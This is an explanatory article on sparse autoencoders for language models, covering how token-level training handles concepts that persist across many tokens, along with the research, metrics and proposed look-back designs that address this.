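# How concepts that persist across tokens affect sparse autoencoders for language models

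## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that last for many tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the vectors of numbers a larger language model computes as it reads a text. It rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text or plural nouns. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network carries out. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing.

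Almost all SAEs process one token position at a time, but much of what a text is about persists across many tokens. For example, a paragraph may discuss biology for a hundred words, and a conversation that starts in French usually continues in French. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that this mismatch explains some well-known faults of SAEs and have built versions that take the order of the text into account.

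### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a vector called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that much of this research uses, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. The model's attention layers bring information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at the word "plants" can reflect the language of the text and the subject of the document so far, as well as the word itself.

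The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on.

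Superposition is the further idea that a model packs in more of these directions than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap does little harm so long as only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing, by starting from the sum and finding the directions that went into it. (Both ideas are still hypotheses. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, treat superposition as a useful framework while noting that others have found counterexamples.)

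### A sentence about photosynthesis

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use a short example to separate concepts that last from concepts that don't: "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." If each word counts as one token, the sentence has eleven tokens, and an idealised account of three concepts in it looks like this:

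| Concept | Photosynthesis | is the process by which | plants | convert sunlight into energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of plant biology | present | present | present | present |
| Capitalized first word | present | – | – | – |
| Plural noun | – | – | present | – |

The capital letter matters at only one token, while the topic is present at all eleven, including "by", a word unrelated to biology. An SAE that receives just the activation for "by" can detect the topic only because attention has already carried it into that activation.

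Short-lived latents were among the first that researchers found. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), an early application of SAEs to language models, describes latents that fired only on apostrophes, on periods, on the word "the" or on line breaks.

### The objective

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and computes a code:

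$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code $f(x)$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one for each latent, and $m$ is usually several times larger than $d$. Training sets the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ ($m \times d$) and $W_{\text{dec}}$ ($d \times m$) and the offset vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and, in some designs, small positive ones too, so that most of the code is zero. A latent is active, or fires, at a token when its entry in the code is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", which makes them easy to confuse with the concepts they are supposed to capture, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso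 keep the two words apart.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 latents, and on average 20 of them are active at each token.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

averaged over a great many activations (eight billion for Bricken and colleagues). The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, $S$, is larger when the code is less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the SAE gives up for sparsity.

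A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity. It has no term for whether a latent matches a concept, and Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that optimizing the loss is different from recovering the structure researchers are looking for. The loss also has no term that connects one token to another. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret this in *Priors in Time* as a hidden assumption that codes at different tokens are independent.

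### Keeping the code sparse

The 2023 papers used an L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the entries of the code. This pushes weak entries to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose an activation is $a$ times a single direction of length 1. The latent for that direction should have the value $a$, but the value $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $a - \lambda/2$, so the reconstruction is too small. Training could also reduce the penalty by halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues held every direction to length 1.

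TopK SAEs, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to GPT-2 and GPT-4, drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries at each token and sets the rest to zero. This removes the shrinkage, but every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is the first in a document or comes at the end of a complex argument.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed that rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. In a training batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across the batch, so $k$ becomes an average and some tokens get more latents than others. Some tokens used a single latent (mostly the marker that opens a text, which carries little information), and others used more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch, so the code for a token no longer depends on the other tokens processed with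 it. JumpReLU SAEs, another common design, use thresholds from the start and learn a separate one for each latent.

A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss in a different way. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full dictionary, and require a good reconstruction from each:

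$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone. (The full version adds a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing; TopK and BatchTopK SAEs commonly have one as well.) The first $m_1$ latents have to do as well as they can with no help from the others. A small set does best if its latents are useful on many tokens, so general concepts tend to end up near the front and narrow ones further back. In the photosynthesis sentence, one would expect "plant biology" to come earlier in the dictionary than a latent for the word "sunlight". Nothing in the loss requires the early latents to stay active from one token to the next, though. "General" here means useful on many tokens, and a latent for nouns would qualify.

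### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly, and other designs reach a target L0 by adjusting $\lambda$. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160 on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

Two related numbers measure reconstruction quality. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* defines normalized error as the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. Bhalla and colleagues compute the fraction of variance explained as $1 - \text{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\text{Var}(x)$. If the errors average out to zero, the two numbers sum to one.

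Papers do not all use the same baseline for explained variance, and the choice matters for slow-moving concepts. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the average activation. Suppose activations have an average squared length of 100, where 80 comes from a constant part that every activation shares and 20 from variation around it. An SAE with a squared error of 5 then has an explained variance of 75% if the average is subtracted and 95% if it is not, because the constant part is included in the total.

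Lubana and colleagues report both measures and find something similar. On stories, their BatchTopK SAE has a normalized error of 0.152 but explains only 0.72 of the variance, so the two measures evidently use different baselines. They note that the steady, contextual part of the signal dominates normalized error, while variance explained depends more on what changes from token to token. When they scored a reconstruction made only of what was new at each token, its normalized error was 4.03, far worse than the baseline, yet it explained 0.64 of the variance. An SAE could therefore score reasonably well on variance explained while missing most of what persists.

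Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, that an SAE of unlimited size with an L0 of 1 could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, since it could keep a separate latent for each one. Two of their other tests come closer to measuring whether latents are meaningful.

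The automated interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts a latent's behaviour. A language model writes the description from passages where the latent fires, and then a model uses the description to predict which new passages will make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, though the version that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023 correlated predicted with actual activation strengths. A high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the topic of a passage, because it can be easiest to score well with a latent that fires on one particular token. Bricken and colleagues ran their version on a model with random weights and got a higher median score than on the trained model, partly because so many of the random model's latents responded to single tokens.

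Sparse probing starts from a concept that researchers have labelled in advance, such as "this text is about biology". They pick the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a simple linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means one latent captures the concept well. If accuracy is poor at $k = 1$ but good at $k = 20$, the concept is probably in the code but spread over many latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench's general quality measures, including sparse probing.

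### Four named faults

Feature splitting occurs when a broad concept is divided among several narrower latents, typically as the dictionary grows. For example, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks may replace one for punctuation. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire where it should because a more specific latent already includes its direction. For example, a latent for female names may fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent. Feature duplication occurs when several latents represent effectively the same concept. Feature hedging occurs when one latent mixes correlated concepts because the dictionary or the sparsity budget (the number of latents allowed to be active) is too small to separate them.

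### Shuffling

Researchers usually shuffle the activations before training so that those from neighbouring tokens do not arrive together. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million stretches of text, took 250 tokens from each and shuffled them, so that each batch drew on many different texts. *Llama Scope* explains that activations from the same document are highly correlated, and a batch full of them would be less varied than its size suggests. Shuffling everything at once takes a lot of storage, so *Gemma Scope* (2024) shuffled in buckets of about a million activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a buffer of a million tokens, to avoid unstable training. If documents are about a thousand tokens long, such a buffer holds around a thousand of them, and a batch of 4,096 tokens gets about four from each, at scattered positions.

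Shuffling does not take the context out of an activation. The activation for "by" in the photosynthesis sentence still carries the topic wherever it lands in the shuffled order. What the SAE loses is the chance to compare "by" with "which" and "plants". But an ordinary SAE would make no use of that chance anyway, because its loss scores each token separately, and training on the tokens in their original order would mostly just make the process less steady. (BatchTopK is a partial exception, since the tokens in a batch compete for the same budget.)

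Text length sets a firmer limit on how long a concept can last in the training data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* ran its language models on only 64 tokens at a time, and Llama Scope cut its documents off at 1,024 tokens.

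## Measurements of persistence in activations and latents

Two groups have measured how much an activation has in common with those at earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues compared whole activations in Gemma-2-2B and Meta's larger open model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared them along the directions of individual latents, using ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a much smaller research model, Pythia-160M. Both groups used the Pile, an English-language collection of academic papers, web pages, books, code and online discussions.

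### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is roughly the number of directions they spread over. To estimate it at position $t$, Lubana and colleagues took the activation at that position from each of $M$ texts, scaled every activation to length 1 and compared all the pairs:

$$\hat{d}(t) = \frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{i \neq j} \big(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)}\big)^2}$$

The denominator sums the squared cosine similarities, so the estimate is one divided by their average. It equals 1 if all the activations point in the same direction, and $k$ if they are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions.

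The estimated dimension rises steadily with position in both models. For comparison, the researchers built a stationary surrogate, artificial data whose statistics are the same at every position, by shuffling the activations within each text, using a different order for each text. Position 300 in the surrogate, for example, can hold an activation from anywhere in the text. The surrogate's estimated dimension stays nearly flat across positions.

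Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as later activations containing more concepts. This is plausible, but the estimate doesn't count the concepts in any one activation. It is 100 if each activation contains exactly one of 100 perpendicular, equally common concepts, and about 100 if each activation is a random mixture of all 100, with positive and negative weights. So the rise could mean that later activations each contain more concepts, or that texts become easier to tell apart as they go on. (After two tokens, little distinguishes a biology article from a legal one.) Shuffling flattens the curve in either case.

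The level of the estimate is also hard to interpret. In the conference version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues show values for Gemma-2-2B of roughly 90 to 120 on web text and roughly 6 to 10 on Pile text, in separate plots. A component shared by all activations may be one reason, since they don't mention subtracting the average activation when they describe the estimate. If a shared component makes up 30% of every activation's squared length, the average similarity is about 0.3 and the estimate can't exceed about 11.

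### Autocorrelation

Lubana and colleagues measured autocorrelation as the cosine similarity between an activation and the one a given number of tokens earlier (the lag), using lags from 5 to 20. For this measure, they built a different surrogate by replacing the similarities at each lag with their average over all positions. The real similarities vary noticeably with position, unlike the surrogate's.

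This is evidence that the relationship between a token and its recent past changes through a text. It doesn't show how much persists, because the real data and the surrogate have the same average similarity at every lag. The similarities themselves would be a poor guide to persistence, because the description of this measure doesn't mention centring either. Without centring, two activations from unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the earlier example, where a constant part accounts for 80 of an activation's 100 units of squared length.

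### Rebuilding an activation from its context

Lubana and colleagues' most striking number is that 500 preceding tokens explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. To calculate this, they take the $w$ activations before position $t$ and find the vector closest to $x_t$ that one can make by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If $c_{t,w}$ is that vector, the share explained is

$$\frac{\sum_{d} \text{Var}(c_{t,w,d})}{\sum_{d} \text{Var}(x_{t,d})}$$

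where $d$ runs over the numbers in the activation and each variance is across texts. The curves that Lubana and colleagues fitted to their results give 55–59% after 100 tokens and 71–76% after 500.

A large average shared by all texts can't produce the 80%, because for this measure, unlike the other two, the researchers subtract the average over texts before projecting. Even without that subtraction, a constant shared by all texts wouldn't change the variance across them.

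The number of context vectors is a bigger concern, because adding directions captures more of a vector whatever the text is about. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions capture about 22% of a vector on average, and 2,304 independent directions capture all of it. Neither surrogate covers this measure. The plots do include a "first token" baseline and a "random directions" baseline, and the latter presumably controls for the number of vectors.

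But random directions are a weak baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so 500 activations from an unrelated text would probably also cover many of the high-variance directions. The plots don't include a projection onto another text's activations, which would separate the effect of staying in one document from this general similarity, so it is unclear how much of the 80% is due to persistence.

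The calculation also uses $x_t$ to choose the multiples, so 80% overstates the share that the context can predict. When Lubana and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct each activation by attending to earlier tokens, it explained 40% of the variance on web text and 29% on stories.

### Persistence along a latent's direction

Two texts can have the same correlation between whole activations with quite different concepts behind it. This is why Luo and colleagues looked at latents individually. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which about 20 are active per token. For latent $j$, with its direction $d_j$ scaled to length 1, they computed the projection $p_j^{(t)} = d_j \cdot x^{(t)}$ at each token, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. They then defined persistence at lag $\tau$ as

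$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

Suppose a latent's projection averages 2 over all tokens and 10 at tokens where the latent fires. If it averages 4 at the tokens 16 places after a firing, then $R_j(16) = (4-2)/(10-2) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the increase remains. A value of 1 means all of the increase remains, and 0 means the projection is back to its overall average. Because the formula subtracts this average, a constant part of the activation doesn't count as persistence.

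The researchers measured lags from 1 to 512 tokens in documents of up to 1,024 tokens. They kept latents that fired at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable firings at every lag, so the results exclude rare latents.

Some persistence would appear in any grammatical text, since neighbouring words depend on each other. To separate this from the effect of a continuing document, Luo and colleagues made control texts by joining sentences from different Pile documents so that no two consecutive sentences came from the same one. Each sentence remains coherent, but the topic keeps changing.

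In both models and both types of SAE, the median latent has high persistence at a lag of one token. In natural documents, its persistence is still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, while in the control it falls to about zero well before that. The fitted persistence decays with lag $\tau$ as $\tau^{-0.32}$ for natural documents and as between $\tau^{-0.87}$ and $\tau^{-0.92}$ for the control. Doubling the lag therefore reduces it by about 20% in natural documents and about 46% in the control. At 512 tokens, the fitted persistence is about 14% of its one-token value in natural documents and less than 0.5% in the control.

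This is better evidence of persistence than the 80% figure, because the control has the same kind of sentences and lacks only the continuing document. It still leaves two distinctions unresolved. The first is between topic and type of document. Joining sentences at random breaks up source code and legal prose as well as subjects, so some of the lasting signal may reflect a document type, such as code, rather than a topic, such as biology.

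$R_j$ also doesn't distinguish a concept that lasts from one that recurs. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "Banach", which might be one token in 50 in a paper on Banach spaces but is almost absent from the Pile as a whole. $R_j(200)$ would then be about 0.02, even if the projection were at its normal level everywhere between mentions. In the photosynthesis sentence, the topic is present even at "by", but $R_j$ can be positive without a concept being present between its mentions.

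The training objective of these SAEs neither rewards persistence nor prevents it, and many of the directions they learned carry a signal that lasts for hundreds of tokens. The persistence comes from the language model's attention layers. The encoder applies the same function at every token, so if the signal along a direction is strong enough at several tokens in a row, the same latent fires at all of them.

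However, $R_j$ measures what is in the later activation, and the code at that token may not include all of it. The projection can be well above average at a token where the latent is inactive, for example because some twenty other latents activate more strongly and use up the sparsity budget.

### Adding past latents to the reconstruction

Luo and colleagues tested whether ordinary SAEs miss some of this persistent signal. They kept each SAE fixed and corrected its reconstruction with the code from $\tau$ tokens earlier:

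$$\hat{x}_{\text{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_{\text{dec}}\big(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)}\big)$$

$w_\tau$ holds one weight per latent, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a latent has a weight of 0.07 and had a value of 10 at the earlier token, the correction adds 0.7 along its direction at the current token. The researchers fitted separate weights for each lag on 200 documents and measured how much of the squared error the correction removed on 100 others.

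| SAE | Error removed, lag 1 | Error removed, longer lag | Average weight, lag 1 | Latents with positive weight, lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 0.068 | 76.2% |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 0.087 | 91.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.068 | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.091 | 81.9% |

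As a control, they refitted the weights using codes from the joined-up sentences while still reconstructing the natural documents. The correction then made the reconstruction slightly worse, and the average weight was close to zero. This rules out the extra weights improving the reconstruction by themselves. But because the control removes all of the real context, including the previous word, it doesn't separate the influence of the document from that of the sentence.

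The gains are real but very small. The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4% of its error recovers about 0.1% of the variance. Much may still persist across tokens, because the SAE already has access to whatever context the current activation contains, and the correction can only help with what the SAE left out. The result suggests that ordinary SAEs leave out little that their own recent codes could restore, at least with one fixed weight per latent.

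Luo and colleagues also tested a more flexible correction that might recover more, letting each past latent in BatchTopK SAEs add back the directions of eight others as well. Choosing the eight with the most similar directions helped more than choosing latents that tend to fire within 16 tokens of the past latent. The latents that fire nearby gave only a small gain over random ones whose directions overlapped equally. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, then, a latent for colleges that fired recently gives little help in reconstructing a related concept such as exams, unless the two directions are already close.

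### Differences between latents

Persistence varies widely across latents. In the correction experiment, between 9% and 24% of latents did not get a positive weight, depending on the model and SAE, so their past activation was not evidence that they would stay active at the next token.

Luo and colleagues also trained a new kind of SAE that learns, for each latent, a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how much of its value to carry to the next token. The coefficients vary widely. For Pythia-160M, the median is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44. For Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model they tested, the median is 0.34 and the 95th percentile 0.62. In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for cosmology has a coefficient of 0.92, and one for the phrase "all of" has a coefficient of about 0.00001. These are not the same latents as in the ordinary SAEs, so the coefficients are only indirect evidence of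 how persistence varies among those latents.

Most of these coefficients imply a much shorter memory than $R_j$ does. A value carried forward at 0.44 per token falls below 2% of its original size after five tokens, whereas the signal along a typical latent's direction is still detectable after hundreds. A likely explanation is that the language model supplies the context again at every token, so carrying it forward in the SAE adds little.

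## What training token by token assumes and what it costs

The pseudonymous language-model writer nostalgebraist made an early criticism of the token-by-token design in a 2024 LessWrong comment, written after Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet in May of that year. A language model turns a text into a table with one row of activations per token, and an ordinary SAE treats the rows as unrelated samples. But no text is in the middle of a long English passage at one token and in the middle of a long Chinese passage at the next. Nostalgebraist argued that anyone who received such tables without knowing their origin would soon notice how closely the rows are related, and would find it bizarre to compress each row separately.

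### Spurious localization

The comment's main argument is about the sparsity penalty. Most concepts that people would recognise are properties of phrases, passages or whole texts, and are equally present at every token in that region. An L1 penalty adds to the SAE's loss each time the concept's latent fires, so the SAE is penalised repeatedly for representing the same fact.

nostalgebraist expected this to have one of two effects. Training might favour latents for short-lived concepts and miss the lasting ones. Or it might find the lasting ones but give them "spurious localization", where the latent fires only at those tokens where the gain in reconstruction happens to exceed the penalty. Someone looking at the results would then see a latent with a clear meaning for the passage as a whole that turns on and off within it for no obvious reason.

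Many of the latents in Anthropic's Sonnet paper puzzled nostalgebraist. The texts that activated a latent most strongly shared an obvious theme, but it was unclear why the latent fired where it did within each text. On this view, a latent labelled "AI agency" fires at scattered points in texts about AI agency, which the label does not convey. This was an impression from reading examples, with no count of how many latents behave this way.

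The comment proposes an SAE whose encoder and decoder both use information from earlier tokens. A latent for English text would fire once, at the first token where the language becomes clear. At later tokens, the encoder would keep the latent off because the earlier codes already include this information, and the decoder would add the "English" direction to the reconstruction as if the latent were still on. If the text switched to Cantonese, the code at that token would mark the end of English and the start of Cantonese. The sparsity budget would then go only to information that the earlier codes don't contain.

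nostalgebraist had no specific architecture in mind and thought the idea might be hard to get working, or might fail altogether. The more serious worry was that an autoencoder with access to earlier tokens could become too powerful. It might chain opaque calculations from one position to the next, and researchers would then have a small version of the problem they started with, which is working out what a network with attention is doing.

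According to the comment, the same activation vector can mean different things in two different texts if it is taken before the last attention layer. The later layers include attention, so the model can still resolve the ambiguity by attending to other tokens. This is a reply to one defence of ordinary SAEs, which holds that a single activation is the right unit to study because the model's later layers read information directly from it.

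### A latent that flickers

The shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes can also produce this flicker. If $s = d \cdot x$ is the activation's projection onto a latent's direction, the best value for the latent is again the projection minus $\lambda/2$, but never below zero:

$$z = \max(0,\; s - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the latent is active only where the projection is above 0.5. Suppose a concept is present at five tokens in a row with varying strength:

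| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection $s$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Latent value $z$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The latent is on for the first, third and fifth tokens and off for the other two, and the squared error left along its direction totals 1.00. If one value could be used for all five tokens and count towards the penalty only once, the best value would be 0.46, and the error would fall to 0.22. A look-back SAE would be designed to reduce error in this way.

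Latents in other SAE designs also switch on and off between tokens. With a penalty on the number of active latents, as in many JumpReLU SAEs, the latent is on wherever $s^2$ exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is 0.25, the latent is on at the same three tokens, but with the full values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. In a TopK SAE, the threshold depends on what else is present at each token, so the latent for a topic can be off at some tokens even if the topic's strength is constant.

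This flicker may not always be spurious. In the table, the activation contains less of the concept at tokens 2 and 4, so a code that is lower there correctly reflects the activation. The latent might also stand for something narrower than its label, such as nouns in texts about AI agency, in which case the mistake would be in the label. The persistence that Luo and colleagues measured is what we would expect from spurious localization, but it doesn't show how often a latent is off while its concept is still present. To measure that, researchers would need texts in which they know where each concept begins and ends.

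### The cost of repeating a concept

Suppose five concepts last throughout a passage of 200 tokens, perhaps its language, subject, genre, speaker and tone, and an SAE allows 20 active latents per token. The passage then has 4,000 slots for active latents. Keeping one latent active for each concept at every token takes 1,000 slots, a quarter of the total. The concepts would take only five slots if the SAE could encode each one once for the whole passage.

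The size of the saving depends on the budget. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, mentions a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models. At 100, the same five concepts take up only 5% of the slots. (Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, replied that the true number of concepts per token might be very high, in which case both budgets are too small.)

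These numbers show that a token-level code is wasteful compared with one that can refer back. They don't show that training is biased against lasting concepts, because a latent that fires at 200 tokens adds to the penalty 200 times but also reduces the reconstruction error 200 times. If a topic's component has length 3 in each activation, its latent can remove up to 9 units of squared error per token while using one slot, and so can a latent for an equally strong punctuation mark. Whether a latent is worth a slot at a given token therefore depends on how strong the concept is in that activation, not on how long the concept lasts. Lasting concepts are less likely to get a slot if they are weak at each token, which may be common but is a separate claim. A concept present in nearly all the training text, such as English in an English corpus, needn't take a slot, since the decoder's constant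 offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can include it.

Imbalanced training data is a rival explanation for why so many latents respond to single words. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that many latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 mostly track simple statistics of the input, such as which token came last, and they suggest that this imbalance is the cause. A forum version of the same name explains that common words and word pairs appear far more often than any specific wider context, so an SAE is trained more often to reconstruct them.

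Their remedy gives the decoder a lookup table with one vector per token in the vocabulary, so the latents no longer have to encode which word is present. The lookup depends only on the current token, so the remedy doesn't use the order of the text. Training reached the same quality about eight times faster across the layers of GPT-2 small, with quality measured by how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity to identify the current word. The speedup is weaker evidence about how SAEs represent the wider context, because it doesn't show that the remaining latents represent topics.

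### The independence prior

Lubana and colleagues state the criticism more formally by treating SAE training as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. MAP estimation chooses the values that are most probable given the data and a prior, a distribution that describes what one expected before seeing the data. Bruno Olshausen and David Field interpreted sparse coding, the neuroscience method that SAEs descend from, in the same way in the 1990s.

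Write $z_t$ for the code at token $t$, and suppose each activation is the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the codes, multiplied by the prior on the codes. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 \;-\; \log P(z_1, \dots, z_T)$$

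The first term is the squared reconstruction error from the SAE's loss, up to a scale factor. For the second term to match the sparsity penalty, $\lambda \sum_t S(z_t)$, the prior has to be

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(z_t)\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2} S(z_t)\Big)$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior splits into one factor per token, which makes the codes independent across tokens. Every factor has the same form, so the codes all come from the same distribution, whatever their position in the text. Lubana and colleagues present this result as Proposition 4.1 and extend it to TopK and BatchTopK by rewriting the limits on active latents as extra penalty terms.

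A prior that treats tokens as independent fits a lasting concept badly. Suppose a latent is active at 2% of tokens. Under this prior, the probability that it is active at 200 particular tokens in a row is $0.02^{200}$, or about $10^{-340}$. If an active latent instead has a 99% chance of staying active at the next token, the probability is $0.02 \times 0.99^{199}$, or about 0.3%. The independence prior gives a run of 200 firings the same probability as 200 firings at any other chosen set of positions.

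Under a prior that treats codes as independent and identically distributed across tokens, the expected number of active latents is the same at the third token as at the five-hundredth. Lubana and colleagues contrast this with the growth in intrinsic dimension they measured over the course of a text.

### Correlated codes and flexible budgets

The codes depend on the data as well as the prior. Suppose the topic's projection is 5 at each of ten consecutive tokens and $\lambda$ is 1. The formula above gives the topic's latent a value of 4.5 at all ten. The codes agree even though the prior treats them as independent, because each activation alone contains strong enough evidence of the topic.

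Codes can differ from samples from the prior in other ways too. Almost every entry in a trained SAE's code is exactly zero, even though an L1 penalty on nonnegative codes corresponds to an exponential prior on each entry, under which the probability of an exact zero is zero.

Lubana and colleagues compared the codes that SAEs produce at different tokens of short stories. The codes from an SAE with an L1 penalty were highly similar throughout a story, which they count as a failure because such codes don't distinguish one part of the story from another. The codes from TopK and BatchTopK SAEs showed only slight, local similarity, and mostly grouped tokens by wording. All three SAEs have the independence prior, so something besides the prior must explain the difference.

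The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. In the flickering example, a projection of 0.4 falls just below the threshold of 0.5, but the latent was active at the tokens on either side, which is a good reason to turn it on. A token-level SAE can use only as much of that information as the language model has already put into the activation.

The corollary about counts also says less than it first appears to. Lubana and colleagues interpret it as an assumption that the number of active latents stays roughly constant. For TopK this is exactly right, but a series of counts can be independent and identically distributed and still vary enormously, as repeated rolls of a die do. Their own appendix says that BatchTopK fixes only the average count, and that JumpReLU doesn't fix even that. If late tokens need 30 latents and early ones need 10, a BatchTopK SAE with an average budget of 20 can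 supply both. (Because the tokens in a batch share a budget, their counts aren't strictly independent, but with thousands of tokens the effect on any one of them is tiny.)

If later activations really are harder to fit within the budget, reconstruction should get worse as a text goes on. Lubana and colleagues report such a decline in a workshop version of their paper. *Gemma Scope* has relevant measurements for SAEs with about 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family as Gemma-2-2B:

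| Where the activations come from | How reconstruction error changes with position |
|---|---|
| Residual stream (the running total that passes from layer to layer) | Rises quickly over the first few tokens, then more slowly, and gradually levels off |
| Attention layers | Rises, but is essentially flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP layers (which process each token separately) | Peaks at around the tenth token, then declines slightly |

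The residual stream fits the prediction best. But the error rises most steeply in the first few tokens, before many lasting concepts can accumulate, and the error for MLP layers falls over most of the text. These are also JumpReLU SAEs, which don't fix the number of active latents per token, so a fixed limit can't be the direct cause of the rise.

### Support switching

Lubana and colleagues also argue that allowing too few active latents damages the geometry of the code. A code's support is its set of active latents, and support switching occurs when an SAE encodes two nearby activations with different supports. In Proposition 4.2, they assume that activations lie on a smooth surface and that the SAE uses exactly $K$ latents. Let $m(x)$ be the number of independent directions in which one can move from $x$ while staying on the surface (two, for the surface of a ball). If $K$ is smaller than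 $m(x)$ and the reconstruction error is low, some neighbourhood of $x$ must contain two points with different supports.

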